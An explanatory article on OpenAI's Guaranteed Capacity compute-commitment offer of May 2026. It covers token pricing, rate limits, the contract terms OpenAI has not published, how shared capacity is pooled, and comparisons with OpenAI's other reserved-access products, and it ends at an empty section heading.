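# OpenAI Guaranteed Capacity: reserving AI compute for one to three years

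## What OpenAI announced in May 2026 and how it sells access to its models

OpenAI Guaranteed Capacity is a contract that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began offering to large business customers on 19 May 2026. The customer promises to spend a set amount each year for one, two or three years. In return, OpenAI gives a discount and assures the customer of access to compute, meaning the chips, power and data centres that train and run AI models. The assurance is worth paying for only if compute is scarce. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the offer, he said he expected compute to stay scarce for some time.

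OpenAI has published very few of the terms. Anyone considering a commitment has to rely on a short product page, Altman's remarks, some press coverage, and the public documentation of how OpenAI sells model use to other customers. This section starts with those standard offerings, because the guarantee is hard to understand without them.

### Tokens and list prices

Businesses that build on OpenAI's models mostly reach them through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's software sends a request over the internet, and a model on OpenAI's machines processes it and returns an answer. OpenAI charges by the token, a fragment of text. In *The Token Price Became a Timetable*, the software blogger paddo (2026) puts a token at roughly three quarters of a word, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words.

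OpenAI charges one rate for the tokens a customer sends (input) and a higher one for the tokens the model returns (output). It charges a much lower rate for cached input, which is text the customer has sent before and OpenAI has kept ready. The table shows the list prices OpenAI set for its three flagship models in autumn 2026, in dollars per million tokens. The last column shows the cost, calculated from those prices, of a million requests with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens each and nothing cached. Each request is about the size of a customer-service question with a few pages of company policy attached.

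| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | One million such requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $55,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $11,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $550 |

The arithmetic follows the formula on OpenAI's rate card for enterprise customers:

token charge = (input tokens × input rate + cached input tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

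The bill differs a hundredfold between the Astra and Luna models. Caching can lower it. If 2,000 of the 3,000 input tokens are the same policy text in every request, the Astra bill falls from $55,000 to $37,000, plus a charge for initially storing the text. Very long requests cost more per token because OpenAI doubles the input rate and raises the output rate by half.

Pay-as-you-go customers make no commitment and pay list price for whatever they use. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch*, cites reporting by The Information that large enterprises commit to spending millions of dollars a year with OpenAI and its rival Anthropic in exchange for discounts. OpenAI's help pages also refer to an "annual Enterprise spend commitment", which customers can use up in any processing mode, fast or slow. Discounts for committed spending are therefore ordinary at both companies,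 and the unusual part of Guaranteed Capacity is its promise of access.

### Rate limits, refusals and delays

OpenAI limits how much each pay-as-you-go organisation may send in a given time. It sets limits on requests per minute, requests per day, tokens per minute (TPM) and tokens per day, and a customer has to stop when it reaches any one of them. In an example from OpenAI's guide for developers, a customer with limits of 20 requests and 150,000 tokens per minute sends 20 requests of 100 tokens each. It then has to stop, although it has used only 2,000 tokens.

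The limits generally rise as a customer spends more. OpenAI sorts paying customers into three usage tiers, Build, Launch and Grow, and moves an organisation up automatically when its total purchases pass a threshold. Some related models share a single limit, so heavy traffic to one leaves less room for the others.

OpenAI counts each request toward a customer's limit as either its estimated length or the longest answer the customer's software permits, whichever is larger. For example, a customer with a limit of 150,000 TPM might send requests of about 400 tokens. If its software permits answers of up to 5,000 tokens, it reaches the limit after 30 requests a minute. If the software permits only 500 tokens, the same limit covers 300 requests. A company that believes it has outgrown its limit may therefore only need to lower the maximum answer length.

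The API rejects a request with error code 429 when a customer has gone over its own limit. The same code with the label "slow_down" means that traffic grew too quickly, which can happen even when the customer is well within its limits. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that traffic above one million input tokens per minute should rise by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a retailer would need about an hour and a half to go from one million to ten million on the morning of a sale.

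Code 503, labeled "server_is_overloaded", means the model is temporarily overloaded through no fault of the customer.

During a shortage, a person using an assistant may notice slow replies rather than an error, because OpenAI's software libraries retry many refused requests automatically. OpenAI advises customers to wait longer after each failure and to add a small random delay so that they don't all retry in the same second. Retrying more often does not help, because failed requests also count towards the per-minute limit.

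The rate limit is therefore only a maximum. A customer with a limit of ten million tokens per minute may send that many, but the limit does not commit OpenAI to processing them. A higher limit fixes ordinary 429 errors but not the 503 errors that a guarantee of access would have to prevent.

Many jobs do not need such a guarantee. OpenAI runs a separate Batch service for jobs that can wait, and these do not count towards the limits on live requests. Heavy afternoon demand matters much less to a company that summarises its archive overnight than to one whose customers are waiting for replies in a chat window.

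### How short capacity was in spring 2026

There is good evidence of a compute shortage across the industry, but less for OpenAI itself. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (27 February 2026), OpenAI reported that weekly users of Codex, its coding assistant, had more than tripled since the start of the year to 1.6 million. It listed compute first among the three things it needed to meet demand. The same post announced $110 billion of new investment, so OpenAI had good reason to emphasize demand. Still, it is hard to provide enough compute when users triple in two months, and coding assistants tend to work through long chains of steps that use far more tokens than a chat does.

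Parekh recalls that in April, Anthropic stopped letting heavy users of other companies' AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a task of many steps largely by itself) run them on its flat-rate subscriptions. This is not strong evidence of scarcity, because a flat-rate plan loses money on its heaviest users even when there are machines to spare, and the decision could have been about price as much as scarcity.

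*OpenAI Turns AI's Capacity Crunch Into a New Enterprise Offering* (Curry, 2026), published on 21 May, provides better evidence of a shortage. Curry wrote that Anthropic had suffered downtime from excessive demand. Google had reportedly begun to scrutinise its employees' use of compute, and many projects got enough only if they could improve Gemini, Google's main AI model. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that the cloud division could be making far more money if Google were not keeping some of its compute for itself. The shortage is probably real, since Google is forgoing cloud sales for lack of machines.

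Google was also adding to the demand. It held its annual I/O conference the same week as OpenAI's announcement and, according to Curry, devoted a good portion of it to agents and coding services, the same compute-heavy uses that were straining capacity across the industry.

None of this measures how often OpenAI itself was refusing requests. A buyer that already sends requests to OpenAI can learn more from its own logs than from the press reports. An hourly count of 503 errors over the past few months would show how much the shortage has affected it so far.

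### The announcement of 19 May

On its product page, OpenAI offers commitments of one to three years, "with discounts that increase based on annual commitment". The customer gets "certainty of access to compute based on spend levels" and can spend the committed amount on any of OpenAI's products, for example partly on API traffic and partly on products its staff use. OpenAI aims the offer at production systems, customer-facing applications, and agents. The capacity is shared, meaning that the same machines serve many customers, though OpenAI wrote "dedicated capacity" in what seems to be an earlier version of the page.

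News reports differ on what determines the discount. Quartz (2026) reported that longer commitments bring larger discounts, and Curry also tied the discount to the length of the term. In TechRadar's *OpenAI will now let your company pay to ensure 'guaranteed capacity'*, pricing depends on annual spending. OpenAI's own wording fits the TechRadar version better, since "annual commitment" most naturally means the amount promised per year, though both could be true. A buyer who signs for three years expecting the longer term to lower the rate should get that in writing, because OpenAI has not clearly said in public that it does.

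Altman wrote in a post on X that sales would continue "until we sell out of our current allocation for this program" and that OpenAI planned to offer the program again later. Capacity would be first come, first served, according to Curry. Altman also said that OpenAI would keep enough capacity for its own products, including ChatGPT and Codex. He did not say how much that would be, but it is a large amount, since ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users at about this time, according to TechRadar.

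Altman's stated reasons were that customers kept asking for certainty and that "we expect that the world will be capacity-constrained for some time". He called the arrangement a "big win-win" because it would also help OpenAI to plan. TechRadar interprets OpenAI's benefit as financial, since predictable revenue from long contracts helps to pay for the next data centres. Altman was selling protection against the shortage he forecast, so his forecast should count for less than the behaviour of Google and Anthropic, which had no part in the sale.

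The guarantee can be seen as a way to ration compute. Signing a contract adds no machines, at least not this year, but it settles in advance which customers OpenAI will serve when there are too few. In return, OpenAI gets a multi-year promise of revenue. That makes the offer less odd than it seemed to Curry, who was surprised that a company struggling to get enough compute would guarantee any.

### The sign-up form and the missing terms

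Interested companies filled in a planning form. According to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI is turning compute access into a product with Guaranteed Capacity*, OpenAI asked about plans for cloud providers, the growth of production workloads, capacity needs over several years, estimated monthly usage, and data residency, meaning the country or region where a customer's data has to stay. These are questions a procurement department would handle, and they are the best public clue to the customers OpenAI had in mind.

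Curry and TechRadar both reported that the form let applicants choose a capacity of more than one billion tokens per minute. One billion tokens is about 750 million words. At the list prices of autumn 2026, using one billion tokens per minute all year would cost about $74 million on GPT-6 Luna, $1.5 billion on GPT-6 Sol and $7.4 billion on GPT-6 Astra. These estimates assume that nine tenths of the tokens are input, one tenth are output and none are cached.

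For comparison, TechRadar puts OpenAI's revenue in spring 2026 at $2 billion a month, with around 40% of it from enterprise customers, or roughly $9.6 billion a year. A single customer running the most expensive model continuously at the top option would generate about three quarters of that enterprise revenue. No customer was going to do this, but the option makes sense for a very large user of a small, cheap model, or as a peak that the customer reaches for a few minutes a day. In either case, a capacity in tokens per minute is hard to interpret without knowing which model it applies to and for how long, and OpenAI has published neither.

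Under OpenAI's rule of thumb for limiting sudden growth, traffic that starts at one million tokens per minute would need more than four hours to reach one billion. OpenAI tells buyers of its other reserved products that they must still slow down when they get a "slow_down" error. It is unknown whether Guaranteed Capacity customers must do the same, but for a business with sharp peaks in traffic, the answer could matter more than the discount.

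maxrave.dev and Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI Guaranteed Capacity Makes AI Compute an Enterprise Planning Issue*, both went through the launch material looking for the commercial terms and found most of them absent. Shapiro concluded that the offer was closer to a custom infrastructure deal than to a price plan. With the gaps that other reports leave, the position is this:

| Term | What OpenAI has stated | What OpenAI has not published |
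|---|---|---|
| Length | One to three years | Whether a longer term earns a larger discount |
| Discount | Increases with annual commitment | The rates, the spending bands, and whether later cuts in list price carry over |
| Minimum spend | Nothing | The threshold, and who is eligible |
| Access | "Certainty", based on spend levels | How many tokens per minute a given sum secures |
| Where it applies | "Supported" cloud providers and model families | Which ones |
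| Changes of plan | "Flexibility to evolve" with the business | What a customer may change, and when |
| Supply | Sale until the allocation runs out, then a later round | The size of the allocation and the date of the next round |

The fourth row is the most serious gap. A customer commits in dollars but needs capacity in tokens per minute. Only OpenAI's sales staff can say how many tokens per minute a given commitment buys, and without that figure the customer cannot tell whether, say, $20 million a year covers its busiest hour.

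### The offer since May

By 21 November 2026 the web address of the sign-up form led instead to OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers*, the sales page for a different product, which OpenAI had been selling since at least July. Reserved Tier is narrower, because the customer buys a fixed processing rate for one model, in dollars per minute, whereas a Guaranteed Capacity commitment can go towards any of OpenAI's products. In the rate-limit guide that was online on 5 December, OpenAI sends enterprise customers with capacity trouble to Reserved Tier for its newer models and to a similar product, Scale Tier, for its older ones, and does not mention Guaranteed Capacity.

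It is not publicly known whether the first allocation sold out, whether a second round has opened, or who any of the customers are. The redirected web address is equally consistent with a sell-out, a decision to steer API customers to the newer product, or a website cleanup.

It is also unclear whether the shortage has lasted in the form Altman described. paddo reports that in August OpenAI ran a 50% discount at two resellers and then cut a list price for three months. Companies do not usually halve their prices while they are turning customers away. Yet on 30 September Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, still saw a shortage behind OpenAI's pricing and pointed to the cost of offering always-on assistants.

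The two are consistent if capacity is short for some models at some hours and idle otherwise. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made that pattern explicit in August, when it began charging twice as much during the busy hours of the working week as at other times. If OpenAI's shortage follows the same pattern, a guarantee is valuable to a customer whose traffic peaks when everyone else's does, and much less valuable to one that can run its work at night. Either kind of customer must now first ask OpenAI whether the May offer is still for sale.

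## Finding out what the guarantee covers

OpenAI's product page for Guaranteed Capacity is only a few hundred words long and omits the figures a buyer needs most. Its exact wording can still help a buyer work out what to ask OpenAI's sales staff.

### What OpenAI's wording commits it to

The central promise is "certainty of access to compute based on spend levels", but the processing rate that a given sum buys depends heavily on the model. At the list prices of autumn 2026, a commitment of $20 million a year would pay for an average of about 2.7 million tokens per minute on GPT-6 Astra, 13.6 million on GPT-6 Sol or 272 million on GPT-6 Luna, assuming that nine tenths of the tokens are input, one tenth are output and none are cached. If a customer signed while using Sol and later moved to Astra, the same commitment could secure only a fifth of the traffic.

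Customers can "draw down", or spend, their commitment on any OpenAI product. This suits a company that does not yet know whether it will spend more on the API or on ChatGPT subscriptions for its staff, but it makes it less clear what the guarantee covers. If the company spends half of its $20 million on subscriptions, OpenAI's wording leaves open whether it has secured API capacity for the whole sum or only for the other half.

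OpenAI also offers "guaranteed spend allocations across supported cloud providers and model families", but doesn't name any. The customer still promises up to three years of spending to one model developer, so Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Offers Certainty of Compute Based on Annual Spend* is generous in presenting this as a way to avoid being tied to one supplier. *OpenAI's Guaranteed Capacity* (2026), a June article on a developer's blog, says the commitment may not cover traffic that a company sends through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, or through independent intermediaries.

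The guide menu beside OpenAI's developer *Changelog* lists Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud under "Cloud providers", so these are the most likely candidates. But a customer that can use OpenAI's models through Amazon cannot assume that its payments to Amazon count towards its commitment to OpenAI, or that the guarantee of access applies there.

According to the same blog article, customers can spend the commitment on models that OpenAI releases during the term. OpenAI's own wording covers only "supported" models, which would allow it to leave a new flagship out of the guarantee, at least at first.

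### Two common misreadings

Some reports described the capacity as dedicated, meaning machines set aside for one customer. TechRadar wrote of "dedicated compute" and Quantum Zeitgeist of "dedicated capacity". They probably took the word from the product page, where OpenAI apparently first offered "Dedicated capacity" and then changed the line to "Guaranteed access to shared capacity". The two surviving copies of the page from the days after the launch differ only in that line. OpenAI most likely changed it because it had promised more than it meant to sell. A buyer should rely on the later wording and be wary of any sales material from May that still has the earlier wording.

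Quartz and Curry also tied the discount to the length of the contract, while OpenAI's wording ties it to the annual commitment. *OpenAI's Guaranteed Capacity* includes a diagram with a base discount for one year, a larger one for two and the largest for three. The difference matters if two customers each promise $30 million in total, one within a single year and the other over three. Under OpenAI's wording, the first customer gets the larger discount because it has committed $30 million a year rather than $10 million. Under the press's reading, the second customer gets the larger discount. Quartz attributes its version to the company, so OpenAI may reward longer terms as well.

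### Rate, volume, uptime and speed

"Access" could mean any of four promises, and a customer can have one of them without the others.

| Promise | What the customer could hold OpenAI to | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | A number of tokens per minute, in every minute | No figure, only "based on spend levels" |
| Volume | A total amount of use over the year | Implied by the commitment in dollars, with no total in tokens |
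| Uptime | The share of the time that the service works | Nothing |
| Speed | How soon an answer starts and how quickly it arrives | Nothing |

The difference between rate and volume is the one most likely to surprise a buyer. The customer with $20 million to spend on GPT-6 Sol averages 13.6 million tokens per minute, but needs about 54 million in its busiest minutes if those run at four times the average. If OpenAI promised only a yearly volume, it could refuse a quarter of that peak traffic every afternoon and offer plenty of capacity at night without breaking the promise. That might not matter to a company that summarises documents, but the guarantee would be almost useless to one whose customers are waiting in a chat window.

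Guarantees of uptime and speed also have gaps. A service can be up all day while rejecting every request above a low limit, and a request that takes two minutes counts as processed even if the user left after one.

OpenAI does publish such figures elsewhere. Its *Scale Tier for API Customers* gives a rate in tokens per minute, 99.9% uptime and a minimum speed. The figures may be missing here only because OpenAI negotiates them with each customer. The sign-up form is some evidence for this, since applicants chose a capacity in tokens per minute. OpenAI evidently had a rate in mind for each customer, so a customer can reasonably ask for that rate in the contract.

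### How a seller can guarantee shared machines

Customers rarely all reach peak demand at the same time, so a seller can promise each one enough capacity for its peak while owning far fewer machines than all the peaks combined would require.

Suppose that 100 customers each use 4 units of compute on average and never more than 10. Their use has a standard deviation of 3, which measures how far it typically strays from the average. Dedicated machines for every customer's peak would take 1,000 units, and on average 600 of them would stand idle. If the customers share machines and their demands are independent (one customer's busy minute has no connection with another's), the ups and downs largely cancel. Total demand averages 400 units, with a standard deviation of

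√(100 × 3²) = 30

A seller that keeps three standard deviations in reserve needs 400 + 3 × 30 = 490 units, about half of what dedicated machines would take. If total demand follows a bell curve, it exceeds 490 units about 0.1% of the time, or about 12 hours a year.

Less cancels when customers' demands move together. Correlation measures this on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means perfectly in step. For *n* customers, each with standard deviation *σ*, and a correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, the standard deviation of total demand is

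√(*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ*²)

At a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is √(900 + 26,730), or about 166. The seller then needs 400 + 3 × 166, or about 900 units. The table shows how quickly the requirement grows as the correlation rises, and what happens to a seller that assumed independence and built only 490 units.

| Correlation between customers | Units the seller needs | Share of the time that 490 units fall short |
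|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 620 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 700 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 900 | 29% |

The percentages are approximate because the bell curve is less accurate when customers' demand rises and falls together. Even so, a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice in any one customer's records, raises the number of bad hours a year from 12 to more than 900. Signing up more customers does not solve the problem. At a correlation of 0.3, the seller needs about 9 units per customer whether it has a hundred customers or ten thousand, because shared swings in demand do not cancel out.

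Unlike the seller in this example, OpenAI can interrupt other work. When guaranteed customers all reach peak demand at once, it can refuse pay-as-you-go requests or delay Batch jobs, and on quiet days those jobs can use the spare machines. With enough interruptible work, a shared guarantee could be nearly as firm as a dedicated one and much cheaper to provide. How much interruptible work OpenAI has is unknown. Altman's assurance that ChatGPT and Codex will have enough capacity also limits what OpenAI can take from them in a shortage.

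### Why demand rises at the same time

The working day is the most regular cause. Suppose all 100 customers are in one time zone, and each averages 7 units during eight office hours and 2.5 units for the rest of the day. The overall average is still 4 units, but the daily rhythm accounts for half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and that alone produces a correlation of 0.5.

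The seller can predict the afternoon peak, which makes it easier to manage. If the remaining variation is independent and equally large by day and by night, the seller needs about 760 units in office hours and about 310 at night. It can sell the spare night capacity at a low price to anyone willing to wait, and customers on other continents would even out demand further. DeepSeek charges more during the busy hours of the working week, which encourages customers to move their use to quieter times.

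Model launches are harder to plan for, because many customers try the new model in the same week and the seller can only guess how many. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, it first gave access to a handful of enterprise customers while it added capacity, but this did not give it enough time. Osmonbekov reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (2026) that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers and upgrades to its $200-a-month plan on 10 September. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of product, had called the demand "unprecedented" the day before. Astra also uses up subscribers' allowances faster than the previous flagship, so a launch can increase both the number of tasks and the compute each one takes.

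OpenAI had done much the same in November 2023, when it paused sign-ups to its $20 plan after a surge following its first developer conference. By OpenAI's own figures, its available compute grew more than ninefold between the two events.

Both pauses concerned ChatGPT subscriptions, so neither is evidence that OpenAI was refusing API requests from businesses. The September pause does suggest that OpenAI puts existing customers first, because the company left existing $200 accounts alone and made new subscribers wait. A Guaranteed Capacity customer could reasonably hope for the same treatment. But the guarantee also has to hold if a hundred existing customers all switch to Astra on the same morning, and serving them is harder than turning away new subscribers.

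### Questions to put in writing

In mid-June, according to *OpenAI's Guaranteed Capacity*, OpenAI had still not documented the uptime and speed terms, whether the capacity was tied to a region, or how customers would direct requests to it. A buyer should ask about these and the other gaps in writing, before it signs:

1. How many tokens per minute does the commitment secure on each model, and how do input, cached and output tokens count towards that rate?
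2. Does the rate hold in every minute, or only as an average over an hour, a day or a year?
3. Does spending on ChatGPT and other products reduce the API capacity that the commitment secures?
4. Does access continue at the same rate after the customer has used up the year's commitment?
5. In a shortage, whose requests does OpenAI refuse first, and do ChatGPT and Codex come before guaranteed customers?
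6. If every guaranteed customer used its full rate at once, what share of that demand could OpenAI serve?
7. On which cloud providers, and in which regions, does the guarantee apply?
8. Does the guarantee cover a new model from the day of its release?
9. Must guaranteed customers still slow down when they get a "slow_down" error?
10. What uptime and speed does OpenAI promise, over what period does it measure them, and whose records settle a dispute?

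The question about using up the commitment matters most to a fast-growing customer. If the customer spends its $20 million by the end of September, a guarantee "based on spend levels" might lapse for the last three months of the year, when the customer needs it most.

OpenAI may well decline to say how much of the guaranteed demand it could serve at once. If so, the buyer should treat the guarantee as a place near the front of the queue, which is worth less than a reserved amount of compute.

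The period of measurement can decide whether a failure counts. Suppose OpenAI measures speed by the median request (the middle one when ranked by speed) in each five-minute period. If traffic is steady and everything stalls for one of the five minutes, only a fifth of the requests are slow and the median hardly changes.

### Checking the guarantee against the customer's own logs

OpenAI's public status page is of little use for this. According to an incident notice there, *Business plan subscription checkout issues on web and mobile web*, availability figures are aggregates across all tiers, models and error types, and an individual customer's availability may differ. If one customer sends a thousandth of all requests and all of them fail for an hour, the aggregate figure for that hour drops by only 0.1 percentage points.

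The customer therefore needs its own record of every request: the time, the model, the cloud provider and region, the number of tokens, the maximum answer length, any error code with its label, and how long the answer took to start and to finish. The record must also include refusals that automatic retries hide from users. OpenAI's responses include a "service_tier" field, which identifies the class of service that processed the request. *OpenAI's Guaranteed Capacity* recommends checking this field for requests that OpenAI has moved from its faster, more expensive Priority service to the standard one. The customer should also ask whether guaranteed requests have their own label.

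With these records, the customer can compare each minute's traffic with the rate in the contract. Suppose the contract secures 10 million tokens per minute. At 2:03 pm the customer sends 9 million, and OpenAI breaks the guarantee by processing only 7.5 million and refusing the rest with 503 errors. At 2:04 the customer sends 13 million, and OpenAI processes 10 million and refuses 3 million. OpenAI has kept the guarantee in that minute, although it refused twice as many tokens as in the minute before. Counting errors alone would make 2:04 look worse than 2:03, and a monthly average would hide both minutes.

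For this comparison, the customer should count each request once, in the minute when its software first sent it. Otherwise, retries inflate the apparent demand and can make a failure by OpenAI look like excessive use by the customer. The customer should also treat ordinary 429 errors separately. If they appear while traffic is below the guaranteed rate, the cause may be an account rate limit that is too low or software that permits needlessly long answers, rather than a problem with the machines.

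A year without refusals could mean that the guarantee worked, or that there was no shortage to protect against. The customer can find out which by running a second account with no commitment and sending one request a minute to the same model in the same region. On GPT-6 Sol, with 3,000 input and 500 output tokens per request, this costs about $5,800 a year. When OpenAI refuses the second account's requests and serves the guaranteed ones, the guarantee is working. When it serves both, the guarantee has not yet been tested. When it refuses both about equally often, the customer is not getting the priority it is paying for.

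## Choosing among the ways to reserve capacity

A company that finds the guarantee too vague can secure capacity in other ways. OpenAI has sold four other kinds of reserved or prioritised access and has published prices and uptime figures for most of them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell reservations, and Anthropic used to. A firm promise of capacity usually costs more than pay-as-you-go, so an offer of assured access at a discount deserves some suspicion.

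### Reserved instances

Reserved instances, one of OpenAI's older products, let customers rent dedicated machines. According to OpenAI's *Reserved Capacity*, rent was $260 a month per unit of compute on a three-month term, or $220 a month on a one-year term. Each instance, or running copy of a model, needed a fixed number of units.

One GPT-5 instance needed 270 units, which cost $70,200 a month on the three-month term. OpenAI required at least three instances, so the smallest GPT-5 deployment cost $210,600 a month, or $631,800 for the three months. On the one-year term, it cost $178,200 a month, or about $2.1 million in total.

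OpenAI sold the machines, and the customer was responsible for getting as many tokens out of them as possible, for example by caching or by accepting slower answers in return for higher total output. At GPT-5's list prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, three instances on the shorter term had to process about 2.3 million tokens per minute, day and night, to match the cost of pay-as-you-go. This assumes that 90% of the tokens are input and none are cached. OpenAI listed no throughput for an instance, so a buyer had to test its own workload to find out whether the instances could reach that rate.

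The customer also got on-call engineers and chose when to move to a newer version of the model. OpenAI committed to 99.5% uptime, which allows about 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. That is weaker than the 99.9% it promises on some shared machines, which allows 43 minutes. This may be because a customer with three instances has few spares when one fails, while a large shared pool has many.

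These customers could benefit from a cut in list price only if OpenAI made it because a model had become more efficient, rather than for commercial reasons. They could then update to that model and get more tokens from the same machines.

OpenAI still mentioned Reserved Capacity on its pricing page in June 2026. By November, the product's old web address led to the Reserved Tier page.

### Scale Tier

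For models older than GPT-5.6, OpenAI sells Scale Tier, a fixed number of tokens per minute on one version of one model. Customers buy it in units, each for at least 30 days. A GPT-5.4 unit covers 50,000 tokens per minute and costs $300 a day.

A customer that uses the whole unit all day processes 72 million input tokens. At GPT-5.4's list price of $2.50 per million, those tokens would cost $180 on pay-as-you-go. The reservation costs $300, two thirds more. A customer that uses only half the unit still pays $300, for tokens that would have cost $90.

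The list price can be checked against *Amazon Bedrock*, the price page of Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS charges $2.75 for GPT-5.4 input in its main US regions, the same as OpenAI's price when data is kept in a chosen region, which is 10% above list. Including output does not change the comparison, because each output token uses as much of the unit as six input tokens and costs six times as much at list price.

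For the extra money, OpenAI promises 99.9% uptime and a typical speed above 50 tokens per second. It also adds the purchased rate to the customer's ordinary rate limits. A diagram on the same page compares Scale Tier, at 99.9% uptime and 25 tokens per second, with pay-as-you-go, at 99.5% and 19. The diagram is an illustration and isn't tied to a named model, but it allows a rough estimate of what the extra uptime is worth.

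Moving from 99.5% to 99.9% uptime avoids about 2.9 hours of downtime a month. For one fully used GPT-5.4 unit, the premium is $120 a day, or $3,600 a month, which is $1,250 for each hour of downtime avoided. With 3,000 input and 500 output tokens per request, a unit handles about 500 requests an hour, so if uptime were the only benefit, the premium would pay for itself only when a failed request costs the company more than $2.50. A failed request might well cost a bank that much when a customer is disputing a payment, but it is unlikely to cost a store that much when a shopper asks about opening hours, especially if the shopper can try again.

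The premium is larger on GPT-5.5, where a unit of the same size costs $750 a day, compared with $360 for the same tokens at list price.

Scale Tier is fairly easy to adjust. According to *API Platform*, an OpenAI help page for existing customers, a company signs one order form and can then add or cancel units in its account settings. OpenAI suggests a number of units based on the past 30 days of traffic and applies any discount from the order form to the invoice. Requests use the reserved capacity while there is room, and the usage dashboard shows that traffic separately. A company can therefore reserve a little, check its usage after a month and adjust, which a one-year contract does not allow.

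### Fast mode

Fast mode, which OpenAI called Priority processing until 30 July 2026, requires no reservation. The customer marks individual requests as fast, or sets fast mode as the default for a project, and pays more per token. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* gives prices for GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna that are double the list prices. A million requests on GPT-6 Sol, each with 3,000 input and 500 output tokens, would cost $22,000 instead of $11,000.

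OpenAI promises 99.9% uptime for all of these models, but has set no minimum speed for any GPT-6 model. A company that needs a minimum speed in its contract has to use an older model or negotiate. The July version of OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* limited the promises on uptime and speed to Enterprise customers, so a smaller company could pay double and have no claim if the service failed.

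On older models, Fast mode comes with the same promises as Scale Tier, so their prices can be compared directly. A GPT-5.4 unit costs $300 a day in Scale Tier, and the tokens in a fully used unit would cost $360 in Fast mode. Scale Tier is therefore cheaper only if the customer uses more than five sixths of what it reserves on average, including nights and weekends. The fraction is the same for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so OpenAI probably derived one set of prices from the other. Few businesses with human users have traffic that steady, so Fast mode would be cheaper for most of them.

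The argument for a reservation is stronger when the customer needs more volume. Fast requests count towards the same rate limits as ordinary ones, so paying double does not let a customer send more. Fast mode is also least dependable during a sudden surge in traffic, which is when a retailer might want to pay for it. OpenAI warns in its *Fast mode FAQ* that it may process some requests at standard speed and price if Fast mode is running slowly and the customer's traffic is rising too quickly. It advises customers who often run into this to buy Scale Tier.

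Legal restrictions on where a company keeps its data can also affect its choice of model. OpenAI supports European data residency in Fast mode for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but not for Astra. OpenAI sells a separate service called Ultrafast for work that needs even faster answers from Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Reserved Tier

For GPT-5.6 and newer models, OpenAI measures reserved capacity in money instead of tokens. In OpenAI's example, a customer reserves $2 per minute for GPT-5.6. The reservation covers up to $2 of requests each minute at list price. If the requests in a given minute would cost $2.75, the customer pays the other $0.75 at pay-as-you-go rates.

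Unused capacity does not carry over from one minute to the next. Suppose a customer's requests cost $1 in one minute and $3 in the next. The customer would pay $4 on pay-as-you-go. With the reservation, it pays $2 for each minute plus $1 for the excess in the second, or $5 in total, even though its average use matched the reservation.

These figures assume that reserving a dollar of use costs a dollar. If so, a fully used reservation costs the same as pay-as-you-go, without Scale Tier's two-thirds premium. A customer that used only 60% of its reservation would in effect pay that premium too. OpenAI applies discounts separately, so a buyer should ask the sales staff for the actual charge per reserved dollar, the minimum term, and the uptime and speed commitments.

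A reservation in dollars is more flexible than one in tokens. The customer does not have to predict its mix of input and output tokens, and can use the reservation for standard or fast requests, long or short, in different regions. OpenAI excludes only Batch and Flex, its two cheaper services for work that can wait.

The amount of traffic the reservation covers is harder to work out, though. If nine tenths of the tokens are input and none are cached, $2 per minute covers about 714,000 TPM on GPT-6 Sol and 143,000 on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI probably counts fast requests at their own price, in which case they use up the reservation twice as quickly. An engineer who switches a project to Fast mode could then halve the company's protected traffic without changing the contract. A cut in the model's list price would let the same reservation cover more tokens.

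The customer also has to choose a model. GPT-5.6, the one in OpenAI's example, comes in three sizes, and in Fast mode the largest costs twenty times as much as the smallest. A buyer should ask whether one reservation covers all three sizes and whether it can be moved to a successor model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by November it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra in Fast mode for a fifth less. A customer that had reserved GPT-6 Astra for a year would have wanted to switch within weeks.

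### Where Guaranteed Capacity fits

Guaranteed Capacity discounts spending on any OpenAI product, while Scale Tier and Reserved Tier each secure a stated amount of capacity on one model. These two tiers are less flexible, but the customer can check whether it got the capacity it paid for.

The difference in cost can be large. The customer from the previous section commits $20 million a year and spends it all on GPT-6 Sol. It uses about $38 worth per minute on average and four times that, about $152, in its busiest minutes. Reserving that peak around the clock through Reserved Tier would cost about $80 million a year before any discount. If Guaranteed Capacity secured the same peak for $20 million and also gave a discount, customers would have no good reason to buy Reserved Tier.

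OpenAI still sells Reserved Tier. The most likely explanation is that the guarantee covers less than every customer's full peak, such as average use or a place near the front of the queue. OpenAI may instead be giving better terms to customers who commit for years. Either way, a buyer can check a sales pitch against the price of Reserved Tier. The closer the offer comes to protecting peak use for free, the more reason the buyer has to read the contract carefully.

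OpenAI does not explain in its description of Guaranteed Capacity how the offer combines with these other products. A Reserved Tier purchase should count towards the commitment, as other OpenAI products do. But OpenAI does not say whether the discount applies to that purchase, or whether a customer with Guaranteed Capacity also needs Reserved Tier. If Reserved Tier is needed, a customer that has committed $20 million may find that it secured only a discount and has to use part of that money to buy the access it thought it already had.

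### Cloud companies and Anthropic

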